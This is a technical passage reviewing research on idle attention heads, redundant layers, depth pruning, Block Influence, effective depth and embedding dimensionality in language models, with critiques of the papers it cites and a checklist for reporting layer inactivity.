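Averaging over mixed text can still hide a head that is active on only one kind of text. Suppose a head's output norm is 0.05 times the layer average on prose and 2 times the layer average on code, and 5% of the calibration data is code. Its average score is $0.95\times0.05+0.05\times2 = 0.1475$, so a threshold of 0.15 would flag it despite its large output on code. It's safer to calculate a separate score for each kind of text and flag the head only if all of them are low. Even within one kind of text, a high percentile of the output norm is worth checking,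 because a head that responds only to apostrophes will have a small output on most tokens.

The 12% figure from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues is an average over prompts, with a different set of heads removed for each prompt. An engineer who wants to delete a fixed set of heads needs ones that are idle on every prompt, and there could be far fewer of those. Removing heads prompt by prompt in this way also doesn't save computation, because the model has to calculate a head's output before its norm can be measured.

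There is some evidence that heads important on one data set are also important on others. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on a second data set for each model, which for the translation model was informal text from the internet. The effects on the two data sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. This is weaker evidence about idle heads, because their effects are small and most of the variation among them could be noise.

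### Reinitializing collapsed heads

If an idle head is just spare capacity, further training might make it useful. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) tried this on BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models. In four of these models, between 31% and 44% of the heads gave most of their attention to the first token. Schallon considers these heads collapsed and attributes this to ALiBi, the method BLOOM uses to represent position.

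ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, and every head has its own slope. In each layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the slope falls from 0.7071 for head 0 to 0.0039 for head 15, so at a distance of 100 tokens the penalty is 70.71 for head 0 and 0.39 for head 15. The collapsed heads are mostly heads 9 to 15, which have the weakest penalties according to the paper's own list of slopes, yet the paper attributes the collapse to steep penalties.

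The slopes may offer a simpler explanation. The first token is far away from most positions, so a head with a steep slope can hardly attend to it. Heads with gentle slopes can, and they use it as a sink, as heads do in other models. The share of such heads in BLOOM isn't unusual either. Schallon counted heads that gave the first token more than half of their attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't use ALiBi, 46% of the heads pass Barbero and colleagues' stricter threshold of 0.8.

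To repair the heads, Schallon gave their query, key and value matrices new random weights and set their output weights to zero so they would not disturb the model at first. Schallon then trained only these heads and froze everything else. After two rounds, 379 of the 384 heads counted as healthy, up from 242. Training the collapsed heads without new random weights repaired none of them.

"Healthy" only describes where a head attends, however. The perplexities don't show that the model got better in general:

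| Version of BLOOM 1.7B | 12 varied test prompts | C4 (ordinary web text) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.45 | 32.42 |
| Repaired with a specialized collection of texts | 28.76 | 74.11 |
| Repaired with C4 | 29.59 | 29.30 |

Each repaired model did better on the kind of text it had trained on, and both did worse on the varied prompts. Schallon plausibly explains this as specialization, but then the improvement on C4 could come simply from training about 300 million parameters on C4. In another experiment, Schallon also reinitialized 14 heads that had been healthy from the start, and the perplexity on training text fell even further before the model began to overfit. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from repairing idle heads.

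Removing the recovered heads again and measuring the loss would show whether the model now uses them. A fair comparison would also train the same number of parameters on the same text without reinitializing anything, and report the perplexity. Until someone does this, the experiment shows that retraining can change where idle heads attend, but not that the original model performed worse because they were idle.

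### Sorting heads with learned gates

You can't tell whether a head is helpful or harmful from its output norm. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each head, as Voita and colleagues did, but keeps the model's own weights frozen. It uses these gates to sort heads into three roles.

The method first fits the gates so that the model predicts the text of a task as well as possible. Starting from that solution, it fits them twice more, once with a slight pressure towards 1, which gives gates $G^+$, and once with a slight pressure towards 0, which gives $G^-$. The gate of a head that matters to the task moves little under either pressure, while the gate of a head that makes no difference moves towards 1 in $G^+$ and towards 0 in $G^-$.

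| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps the task) | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering (hurts the task) | low | low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.98$ and $G^- = 0.03$ has an irrelevance score of 0.95. To check the roles, Nam and colleagues switched heads off in order of their scores. The probability of the correct text fell when they switched off facilitating heads, rose when they switched off interfering heads and hardly changed when they switched off irrelevant ones. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies the same three roles to models' overconfident mistakes.

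Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each task, using four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a head as having a role if its score was at least 0.5. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Irrelevant heads | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 64.6% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
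| Mathematics | 39.0% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

About 70% of the heads helped with syntax in at least one of the ten fits, so the first column doesn't show that most heads do nothing for syntax. Hardly any helped in all ten. The model's weights were the same every time, so the difference must come from which combination of heads each fit selected. If either of two heads can do a job, the pressure towards 0 may switch off one of them in one fit and the other in the next. "Irrelevant" therefore means that the head isn't needed given the other gates in that fit, and it may be a backup. A head that is irrelevant in all ten fits is a much better candidate for removal.

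This also helps explain why gating finds many more dispensable heads than the 12% found using output norms. The gates only have to preserve performance on one task, and the optimizer can search for a set of heads that work well together. Mathematics requires more heads than the other two tasks, which fits with the large drops on GSM8K after Sok and colleagues' pruning.

### Whether the same heads appear in another training run

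Refitting gates on one model doesn't show what would happen if the model were retrained from a different random start. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 26 model designs, 50 times each for the smaller ones and 5 times each for those the size of GPT-2 small.

Head 3 in one run has no particular connection to head 3 in another, so they matched heads by behaviour. They gave both models the same prompts, compared the attention patterns of two heads by cosine similarity, and averaged over the prompts. The stability of head $h$ in run $m$ is its similarity to the best match in the same layer, averaged over the other runs:

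$$S_h = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{k}\;\overline{\cos}\big(A^{(m)}_h,\,A^{(n)}_k\big),$$

where $R$ is the number of runs and $k$ ranges over the heads in that layer of run $n$.

In an 8-layer model, the heads' average stability between training runs was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and this drop in stability was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Weight decay helped, as heads were considerably more stable after training with AdamW than with Adam. The residual stream varied less between runs than the heads did, so different sets of heads seem able to produce similar overall results.

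High stability is weaker evidence than low stability, because attention sinks make almost any two heads look alike. Suppose two heads each give the first token 0.9 of their attention, and each puts the remaining 0.1 on a different token. Their cosine similarity is $0.81/0.82$, or 0.99, although the remaining 0.1 may be the only part that affects the output. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble others in their own layer more than middle heads do, which makes a good match easier to find. Comparing the heads' output vectors would be a useful check.

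A head can be unstable, with no close counterpart in other training runs, and still be used. In deeper layers, such heads tended to be more important than their neighbours. A list of idle heads therefore applies to one trained model, and anyone who trains the same design again has to repeat the search.

Fine-tuning changes head scores much less. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's scores had nearly the same distribution as its base model's. But models with similar scores can differ in how many heads they can lose. The researchers could remove only 8.34% of the heads from the base version of OLMo-2 7B, compared with 19% to 21% from its three fine-tuned versions.

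## Finding layers that do little

Deleting whole layers, which engineers call *depth pruning*, saves computation, while removing idle heads prompt by prompt does not. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, deleted five of the 36 layers of Qwen3 8B and cut the time per run by 12.6%, but perplexity rose by 45% even with the best method in the main comparison. Engineers look for layers whose removal harms the model much less.

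### Five measures of a layer

Let $x$ be the residual stream entering a layer, and $\Delta$ the sum of everything the layer's heads and MLP add to it.

| Measure | Calculation | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|
| Relative update norm | $\lVert\Delta\rVert / \lVert x\rVert$ | The layer adds little compared with what is already there |
| Block Influence | $1-\cos(x,\, x+\Delta)$ | The layer hardly turns the stream |
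| Damage on skipping | Change in predictions when the layer passes on $x$ unchanged | The model does not need the layer on this text |
| Replacement | KL divergence after copying another layer's weights into its place | The other layer can do its work |
| Exchange | KL divergence after two layers trade places | The order of the two layers hardly matters |

Block Influence comes from ShortGPT, a pruning method that Men and colleagues published in 2024. One run of the model gives the update norm and the Block Influence of every layer, averaged over tokens. Neither measure depends on how later layers use $\Delta$.

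Suppose the stream has a length of 100 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 10. Then

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1-\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2+10^2}} \approx 0.005.$$

When a layer's update is small and perpendicular to the residual stream, its Block Influence is about half the square of the ratio of the update's norm to the stream's. An update one-tenth as long as the stream therefore scores only about 0.005.

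An update a tenth as long as the residual stream can still decide a close prediction. Consider the last layer of a model with $d = 4096$ and a final RMSNorm whose gains are all 1. The normalization rescales the stream to a length of 64, so the update is 6.4 long when it reaches the unembedding matrix. If token A's unembedding vector minus token B's has length 0.5, and the update points almost exactly in that direction, the update adds 3.2 logits to A's lead over B. If B would lead by 1 logit without the layer, A leads by 2.2 with it, and A's share of the two tokens' combined probability rises from 27% to 90%.

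Block Influence also doesn't measure changes in the stream's length. An update of length 50 in the stream's direction has a relative norm of 0.5 but a Block Influence of zero. This update lengthens the stream, so every later update changes the stream's direction less.

No positive Block Influence is low enough to guarantee that a layer is safe to remove, because later layers can amplify a small change. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any dataset without repeated inputs, and any positive Block Influence however small, there is a transformer that gets every answer right but gets every answer wrong without its lowest-scoring layer. The other layers in this transformer score higher because they make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the output.

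They found a milder version of this in OLMo, an open model. Layer 16 has a very low Block Influence, yet skipping it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% on ten datasets. Across the middle layers of three models, the correlation between Block Influence and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where −1 would be perfect prediction. The score gave a layer its correct rank in 6.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for a random ordering of 28 layers. Exact rank is a harsh test because layers with similar effects can easily swap ranks, but the correlations are weak too.

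Hinostroza and colleagues recommend measuring the drop in accuracy when a layer is skipped, which varies much more between tasks than Block Influence does. Skipping layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics instructions and by about 1% on a set of code instructions. Skipping layer 23 of Mistral improved its accuracy on the mathematics set by about 25% and reduced it on the code set by about 6%.

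### Late layers mostly serve the current token

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. Most of their main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K mathematics problems. The relative norm of the updates was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle, especially in the attention blocks, and rose again only in the last few layers. The updates also changed direction near the middle. In much of the first half they pointed partly against the residual stream, which erases something already there, and in the second half they pointed partly along it.

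They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_\ell - \Delta_\ell^{\text{skip}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert}.$$

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the updates from later layers only slightly, so these layers depend little on each other's outputs. But skipping one changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping a layer in the first half did.

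In another version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping a layer from the second half made very little difference there. They conclude that the second half mainly adjusts the prediction for the current token. They also used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer. The resulting predictions began to approach the model's final ones at about the depth where the effect on later tokens faded.

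Part of this fading follows from the architecture. A layer can influence later positions only through the attention blocks that come after it. The last layer has none, so its effect on later positions must be zero. The test also keeps the text fixed, so it misses the effect a late layer can have when the model generates text, where changing the current token can change everything that follows.

Csordás and colleagues report the largest change over all positions and prompts rather than the average. This is stronger evidence that late layers have weak influence, because no token in the sample was a strong exception. But the sample had only ten problems, so it may have lacked tokens that late layers affect strongly.

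In tests with 20 problems at each level of difficulty, the models did not rely more on late layers for difficult mathematics or for questions that require several steps. However, in a regression on 132 models, deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks even after controlling for width, which suggests that the extra layers do something.

The pattern of weak late layers is less pronounced in Qwen 3, and the 32-billion-parameter model does not follow it. Its early layers seem to work independently until about layer 40, where the model begins to combine what they wrote at earlier positions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also reports weak late layers in protein language models, but in ESM3, one of these models, the weakest layers are mainly the earliest ones.

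### Why removal studies disagree

Two pruning results suggest that models can do without many of their layers. According to Garcia, ShortGPT removed up to 25% of Llama 2, and Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some open models with little loss after a short retraining. Csordás and colleagues add that the loss was small on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but not on mathematics.

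Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, seem to have found the opposite. They removed one layer at a time from two 80-layer models, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and measured perplexity on web text. Removing any one of the first few layers raised perplexity above 10,000. After those layers, the damage grew with depth. They conclude that shallow layers are more redundant and deep ones "increasingly pivotal".

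Much of the conflict comes from how the studies measure damage. Perplexity depends on the exact probability of the next token, which late layers adjust. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the other three. If removing a late layer halved the probability of all four options, the perplexity on those answers would double and the accuracy would stay the same. Chen and Wei's result fits well with the finding that late layers matter for the current token.

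Gromov's team also retrained the remaining layers, so their result shows that a model can work with fewer layers, not that the missing ones were unused. Chen and Wei changed nothing else in the model. Their figures show how the damage ranks across layers more clearly than how large it is. If perplexity rose by 0.1 for a shallow layer and by 0.3 for a deep one, the damage would have tripled, but an engineer might still accept it.

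Late layers that do little are not necessarily the last layers. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested 31 of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and found that removing any one of 21 of them raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Removing layer 12 had the smallest effect, an increase of 0.22. In a Mistral model, the layers whose removal raised perplexity least were 23 to 27, but removing layers from the very end raised it to 62. Doing the same to a Qwen model raised it to 2,467.

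The most consistent finding is that the first layers are important. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) divided each of four models into 14 to 20 groups of layers and calculated the best possible sets to remove. Each model had three to five groups that more than doubled perplexity when removed individually. These were usually the first groups, and none of the best sets included any of them.

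The damage from switching off components in the middle of a model can depend heavily on the task. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested Falcon-H1, which combines attention with state-space components, another way of carrying information along a text. Switching off the state-space components in the first third of the layers lowered the MMLU score from 56.8% to 25.5%, but switching them off in the last third lowered it only to 53.8%. Switching off attention in the middle third lowered GSM8K accuracy from 40% to zero.

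### The curse of depth

Most current models normalize only the copy of the residual stream that each block reads, which is called *pre-layer normalization*. The stream itself tends to grow with depth, so an update of a given size changes its direction less in later layers.

Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others. After $\ell$ layers the stream has a length of $\sqrt{\ell}$, so the next layer has

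$$\mathrm{BI}_{\ell+1} = 1-\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\ell+1}}.$$

Block Influence would be 0.106 for layer 5 and 0.006 for layer 80, or about 17 times as high for layer 5. But both layers contribute equally to the final stream, which in an 80-layer model is the sum of 80 vectors of equal length. If the other updates stay the same, deleting any one update turns the final stream by the same amount.

Growth of the stream also makes deep layers less sensitive to their input. The derivative of a block's output with respect to the incoming stream is

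$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(x + F(N(x))\big) = I + \frac{\partial F(N(x))}{\partial x}.$$

Since $N$ divides by the size of $x$, making the stream ten times larger while everything else stays the same makes the second term ten times smaller. The derivative then approaches the identity $I$, so the block passes changes in the stream on almost untouched. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, credit Sun and colleagues with describing this in 2025 as the *curse of depth*.

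A model can avoid the curse of depth by learning to add longer vectors to the residual stream in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, layer outputs grow about as fast as the stream. But Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages the larger weights this may require.

The original transformer normalized the stream after each addition:

$$x^{\ell+1} = N\big(x^{\ell} + F(x^{\ell})\big).$$

This *post-layer normalization* keeps the stream from growing, but it makes deep models hard to train. Chen and Wei estimate that each block divides the gradient traveling back along the stream by about $\sqrt2$, so 80 blocks divide it by about $2^{40}$, or roughly a trillion. Their design, Keel, multiplies the stream by the number of blocks before adding the block's output, which keeps the gradient roughly constant in size. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models with 512 attention and MLP blocks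 on a trillion tokens. The Keel version scored 60.9% on GSM8K, and the pre-normalized version scored 51.0%.

The comparison shows that the arrangement of normalization matters for very deep models. But Keel also trained with a 50% higher learning rate, which was too high for the other model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using depth better. Chen and Wei's removal test doesn't fit the simplest version of the curse either. In both designs, removing deep layers did more damage than removing shallow ones, apart from the critical first few. Keel mainly increased the damage from removing shallow layers.

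### A baseline for effective depth

*Effective depth* is an attempt to express the similarity of a model's layers as one number. Gahtan and colleagues' definition is equivalent to

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1+\frac{2}{L}\sum_{\ell<m} s_{\ell m}},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $s_{\ell m}$ is the similarity between the streams after layers $\ell$ and $m$. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotations. $D_{\text{eff}}$ equals $L$ if the streams at different layers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all alike.

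Models with 7 billion parameters or more scored between 1.15 and 2.30, although they had 32 to 64 layers. It would be easy to conclude that they waste nearly all their depth. But Gahtan and colleagues calculate what the score would be if every layer added something completely new. If the updates are unrelated to each other and equally large, the stream after layer $m$ contains everything in the stream after an earlier layer $\ell$, plus $m-\ell$ new terms. The similarity of the two streams is then $\ell/m$, and summing over all pairs gives

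$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1+\frac{2}{L}\sum_{\ell<m}\frac{\ell}{m}} = \frac{L}{1+\frac{L-1}{2}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

For 80 layers this is 1.98. The score stays below 2 however many layers the model has, because each stream includes all the earlier ones.

Fifteen of the 16 models scored below this reference, by 21% to 44%. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to updates that resemble each other. Gemma 3 12B scored above the reference at first, but fell below it after the researchers corrected for tokens with extremely long vectors.

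Random weights give low scores too. The table shows $D_{\text{eff}}$ for four of the models, calculated from the published ratios of effective depth to number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 24 | 1.08 | 1.51 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 32 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.41 |

Training lowered $D_{\text{eff}}$ by 29% in Qwen3.5 2B and raised it by 31% in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper stresses that $D_{\text{eff}}/L$ changed by at most 0.018, but dividing by $L$ shrinks every difference. Still, a $D_{\text{eff}}$ near 1 or 2 is normal even for an untrained network, so it isn't evidence that a trained one has stopped using its layers.

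Among five Qwen3.5 models, a lower $D_{\text{eff}}/L$ went with a higher MMLU score (correlation −0.90). However, the larger models in this family also have more layers, which by itself lowers the ratio. Effective depth also doesn't help in choosing layers to remove. When Gahtan and colleagues ranked layers by how much each one changed effective depth, the ranking did worse than Block Influence. Since CKA ignores rotations, a layer that only rotated the residual stream would appear to do nothing.

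### The same model under two tests

In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that a layer's redundancy depends on the test, whereas many pruning methods treat it as a fixed property of the trained model. They removed seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using seven search methods and two criteria: perplexity on C4 (a collection of web text) and a likelihood margin for correct answers to commonsense questions. Searches by perplexity mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and later parts of the model, while searches by answer margin removed layers that were more spread out.

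The simplest search skips one layer at a time, then deletes the seven layers whose removal did the least damage. The table shows the models' perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, after this search with each criterion. The Block Influence results come from *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which reports the same perplexities for the intact models.

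| Basis for choosing seven layers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 6.24 | 9.71 |
| Perplexity on C4 | 14.74 | 17.53 |
| Block Influence | 63.42 | 230.98 |
| Answer margin | 110.06 | 8,623.8 |

Removing about a fifth of the layers without retraining more than doubled perplexity in Llama and nearly doubled it in Qwen3, even when the layers were chosen using the best of the three rankings. The removed layers were therefore not idle as a group.

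Accuracy on six commonsense and reading tests differed by only a few points between the two criteria for choosing which layers to remove. Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.3% when layers were chosen by perplexity and 62.5% when they were chosen by answer margin, compared with 75.9% for the intact model. With nine layers removed from Qwen3 8B, one criterion gave an average perplexity of 32 on three text collections and an accuracy of 54.7%, while the other gave a perplexity of 54,071 and an accuracy of 53.3%. Guessing would score about 37.5%. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the second Qwen3 model had almost lost the ability to predict text.

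Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of objective and data matters more than the search method holds for perplexity but not for accuracy. Changing the criterion moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. More computing did not reliably help. For Llama 3 8B with the answer criterion, the simple ranking took 551 seconds and gave 58.0% accuracy, while the slowest search took 13,869 seconds and gave 60.1%.

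The two criteria used different objectives and different text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the text. A better design would vary them independently, for example by also measuring perplexity on the commonsense questions. Each criterion used only 64 calibration samples, and every result comes from a single random seed.

Which layers are redundant depends on the model as well as the test, so no single list holds for every test. When the search methods all used perplexity, the sets of layers they chose had an average overlap of 0.63 for the Llama models and 0.36 for Qwen3, where 1 means identical sets. For sets of seven layers, that means sharing five or six layers for Llama and three or four for Qwen3, while two random sets would share one or two. Yun and colleagues found that the streams of distant layers are more alike in Qwen3 8B than in Llama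 3.1 8B. The average cosine over all pairs of layers was about 0.62 in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Llama. If many of Qwen3's layers make similar changes, many different sets could be removed with about the same effect on perplexity, which would explain why the searches agreed less.

### Replacing a layer or changing its place

Garcia compares two ways of testing whether layers are equivalent. If $p$ is the original model's prediction, the distances between layers $i$ and $j$ are

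$$d_{\text{replace}} = \max\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow j}),\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{j\leftarrow i})\big), \qquad d_{\text{exchange}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j}).$$

In $p_{i\leftarrow j}$, a copy of layer $j$ replaces layer $i$, so layer $i$'s computation is lost. In $p_{i\leftrightarrow j}$, the two layers swap places, so both still run.

A low exchange distance between two layers doesn't show that either is dispensable. Suppose one layer always adds the vector $u$ and the next always adds a different vector $v$. Their exchange distance is zero, because $u+v = v+u$. But the model may need both vectors, and replacing one layer with the other gives $2u$ or $2v$, which could ruin the prediction. Garcia acknowledges that there is no guarantee and relies on experiments to show that the distance is useful for choosing layers.

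In Qwen3 8B, none of the 102 pairs tested had a replacement distance below 0.10 nats, but 18 had an exchange distance below 0.10. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement distance below 0.05, and all 31 had an exchange distance below 0.10. Garcia then used the distances to choose layers to delete, and compared them with other methods on the same 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. The table shows the rise in perplexity after deleting three layers.

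| Method for choosing three layers | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange distance | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| Replacement distance | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| Skipping test, repeated after each deletion | 11.2% | 28.3% |
| Block Influence | 20.3% | 489.5% |
| Random set | 17.2% | 40.4% |

Choosing between exchange and replacement makes a large difference in Qwen3 and none in Llama. Garcia's 95% intervals for the two methods don't overlap in Qwen3, and in Llama they almost coincide. However, the 10.2% comes from a version limited to a cluster of layers in the middle of Qwen3. Without that restriction, the set selected using exchange distance raised perplexity by 15.3%, only slightly better than the random set. In Llama, neither distance did noticeably better than random at this size. The repeated skipping test, which measures the damage from deletion directly, did well in both models.

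Of the three measures, replacement distance best predicted the damage from deleting single layers in Qwen3, with a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for exchange distance and 0.35 for Block Influence. Yet using it to choose which layers to prune gave a much worse set. Pruning removes only the lowest-ranked layers, and a ranking can be wrong about those even when it is good overall.

Garcia used 500 prompts of 128 tokens for Qwen3 and 100 prompts of 64 tokens for Llama. The experiment also tested pairs up to three layers apart in Qwen3 but only neighbouring layers in Llama. These differences in set-up might partly explain the contrast between the models. Garcia measured perplexity without retraining, so the best choice could be different for a model that someone intends to retrain or one that has to solve mathematics problems.

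### Reporting a layer as inactive

1. Say exactly what was removed: the whole layer, its attention block or its MLP. Skipping a layer is zero ablation of its update, so run mean ablation as well, in case the layer only writes a constant vector.
2. Use the relative update norm and Block Influence only to choose candidates. Compare each layer with others at a similar depth, because both scores tend to fall as the stream grows. Leave out the first position, where the stream can be extremely long.
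3. Skip each candidate on text that played no part in choosing it. Report the KL divergence and the change in loss for the current token. Measure later positions separately, by skipping the layer only up to a certain point in the text.
4. Skip every other layer in the same way and show all the results. Choose the limit for "inactive" before looking at them. The cheapest layers in Garcia's tests still raised perplexity by about 2.5% in Qwen3 8B and 9.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.025 and 0.088 nats per token.
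5. Change the text and the measure separately. At a minimum, include ordinary prose, code and mathematics, and have the model write out some of its answers instead of only choosing between options.
6. Test several layers together before deleting them together, because their separate damages don't simply add up.
7. Report results before and after any retraining. The damage before retraining shows whether the model was using the layer, and the damage afterwards shows whether it can learn to do without it.
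8. Put the conditions in the claim. "Skipping layer 17 of Qwen3 8B raises perplexity by about 2.5% on 5,000 words of Wikipedia text" is a result that others can check. Calling layer 17 inactive would also cover code, mathematics and long documents, which that test did not include.

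## Finding the dimensions that embeddings use

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions in every layer. If the model used only 100 directions in that space, an engineer could shrink every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and a researcher would have much less to explain. PCA gives a quick estimate of how many directions are in use, but the estimate depends on which vectors are included, and one unusual token in each text can outweigh all the others.

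### Three objects to measure

A question about "the dimensions of the embeddings" could concern any of these:

- The *token embedding matrix* $W_E$, a table of weights with one vector for each token in the vocabulary.
- The *residual stream on real text*, measured at a particular layer.
- The *subspace that later layers read*, meaning the directions in which a change to the stream changes the predictions.

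The variance along a direction can differ between the table and the stream because each token appears once in the table, however rare it is in real text. Suppose a tenth of the vocabulary is fragments of web code, whose embeddings lie 10 units from all the others along some direction. The variance along that direction is $0.1\times0.9\times10^2 = 9$ in the table. If the fragments make up one in 10,000 tokens of real text, the variance in the text is only 0.01.

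Finding the subspace that later layers read requires ablation. The weights alone aren't enough to identify it, because an MLP's input matrix usually has more rows than the residual stream has dimensions and responds at least slightly to almost every direction.

### Counting dimensions

Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ be the variances along the principal components. The *explained variance* of the first $k$ components is their share of the total, and the *participation ratio* (PR) combines all the variances into one effective number of dimensions:

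$$\mathrm{EV}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one line, to $d$, when the variance is the same in every direction (*Off-Axis, On Purpose*, 2026).

The two measures can disagree widely. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each. The total is 199, so

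$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{199^2}{100^2+99} = 3.9.$$

But the first component holds only half of the variance, and reaching 95% takes 91 components. Both 4 and 91 would be correct counts of this space's dimensions.

Real spectra often have no obvious cutoff. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (Conjecture, 2023) reports that the variances of GPT-2's residual stream roughly follow a power law. If the variance of component $i$ were proportional to $1/i$ in a 768-dimensional stream, the participation ratio would be 32, while keeping 90%, 95% or 99% of the variance would take about 370, 540 or 710 components.

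Small samples make the dimension count too low. *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out that the covariance of $N$ vectors has a rank of at most $N-1$, which limits any estimate based on it. If a stream with $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions varied equally in all directions, 500 independent samples would give a participation ratio of about $dN/(d+N)$, or 446. Getting within 5% of the true value would take about 19 samples per dimension, or 78,000 samples. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so real text would require more.

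For a weight matrix, *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses the squared singular values in place of the variances. Other papers apply the formula to neurons, which estimates how many neurons are in use rather than how many directions. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small non-transformer networks to add numbers modulo 31. One layer had 256 neurons. Its participation ratio was about 154 when computed from the norm of each neuron's outgoing weights, and about 108 when computed from the change in the correct answer's logit after removing each neuron. When they evened out the size of the training signal across neurons, the norm-based count rose to 254, although the network still used the same algorithm. The number of neurons in use is therefore a poor measure of the number of directions a computation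 needs.

### Two directions for each frequency

Modular arithmetic has a known structure, so researchers can check whether a model's dimensions match it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The model had a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons.

The model places each number $a$ on a circle, at the point

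$$\big(\cos w_k a,\; \sin w_k a\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

The model needs both the cosine and sine directions because the cosine alone is the same for $a$ and $113-a$. The attention heads and the MLP then use trigonometric identities to combine the two inputs into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The output matrices give each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

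With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 times as much as the right one. The best wrong answer differs between frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies clearly separates the right answer from the others.

Nanda and colleagues took a Fourier transform of the embedding matrix across the 113 input numbers. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had a substantial norm, which suggests about 12 directions, two per frequency. But later parts of the model made significant use of only 5 of those frequencies, so a count from the embedding matrix alone would have included two directions that the rest of the model largely ignores.

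The matrix that maps the MLP's neurons to the logits lay almost entirely in the span of the 10 directions for those five frequencies. The researchers altered the MLP's activations to test whether the model depended on these directions.

| MLP activations | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.00000024 |
| Only the 10 directions kept | 0.00000012 |
| Only the 10 directions removed | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the model did worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Discarding the other 502 dimensions did no harm. It halved the loss, as the second row shows, but this makes no practical difference because the model was already almost perfect.

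They also removed one frequency at a time from the logits. The loss rose significantly when they removed any of the five, but not when they removed any of the other 51. Each of those 51 is a control of the same size as one of the five, but hardly any of the output varied along it.

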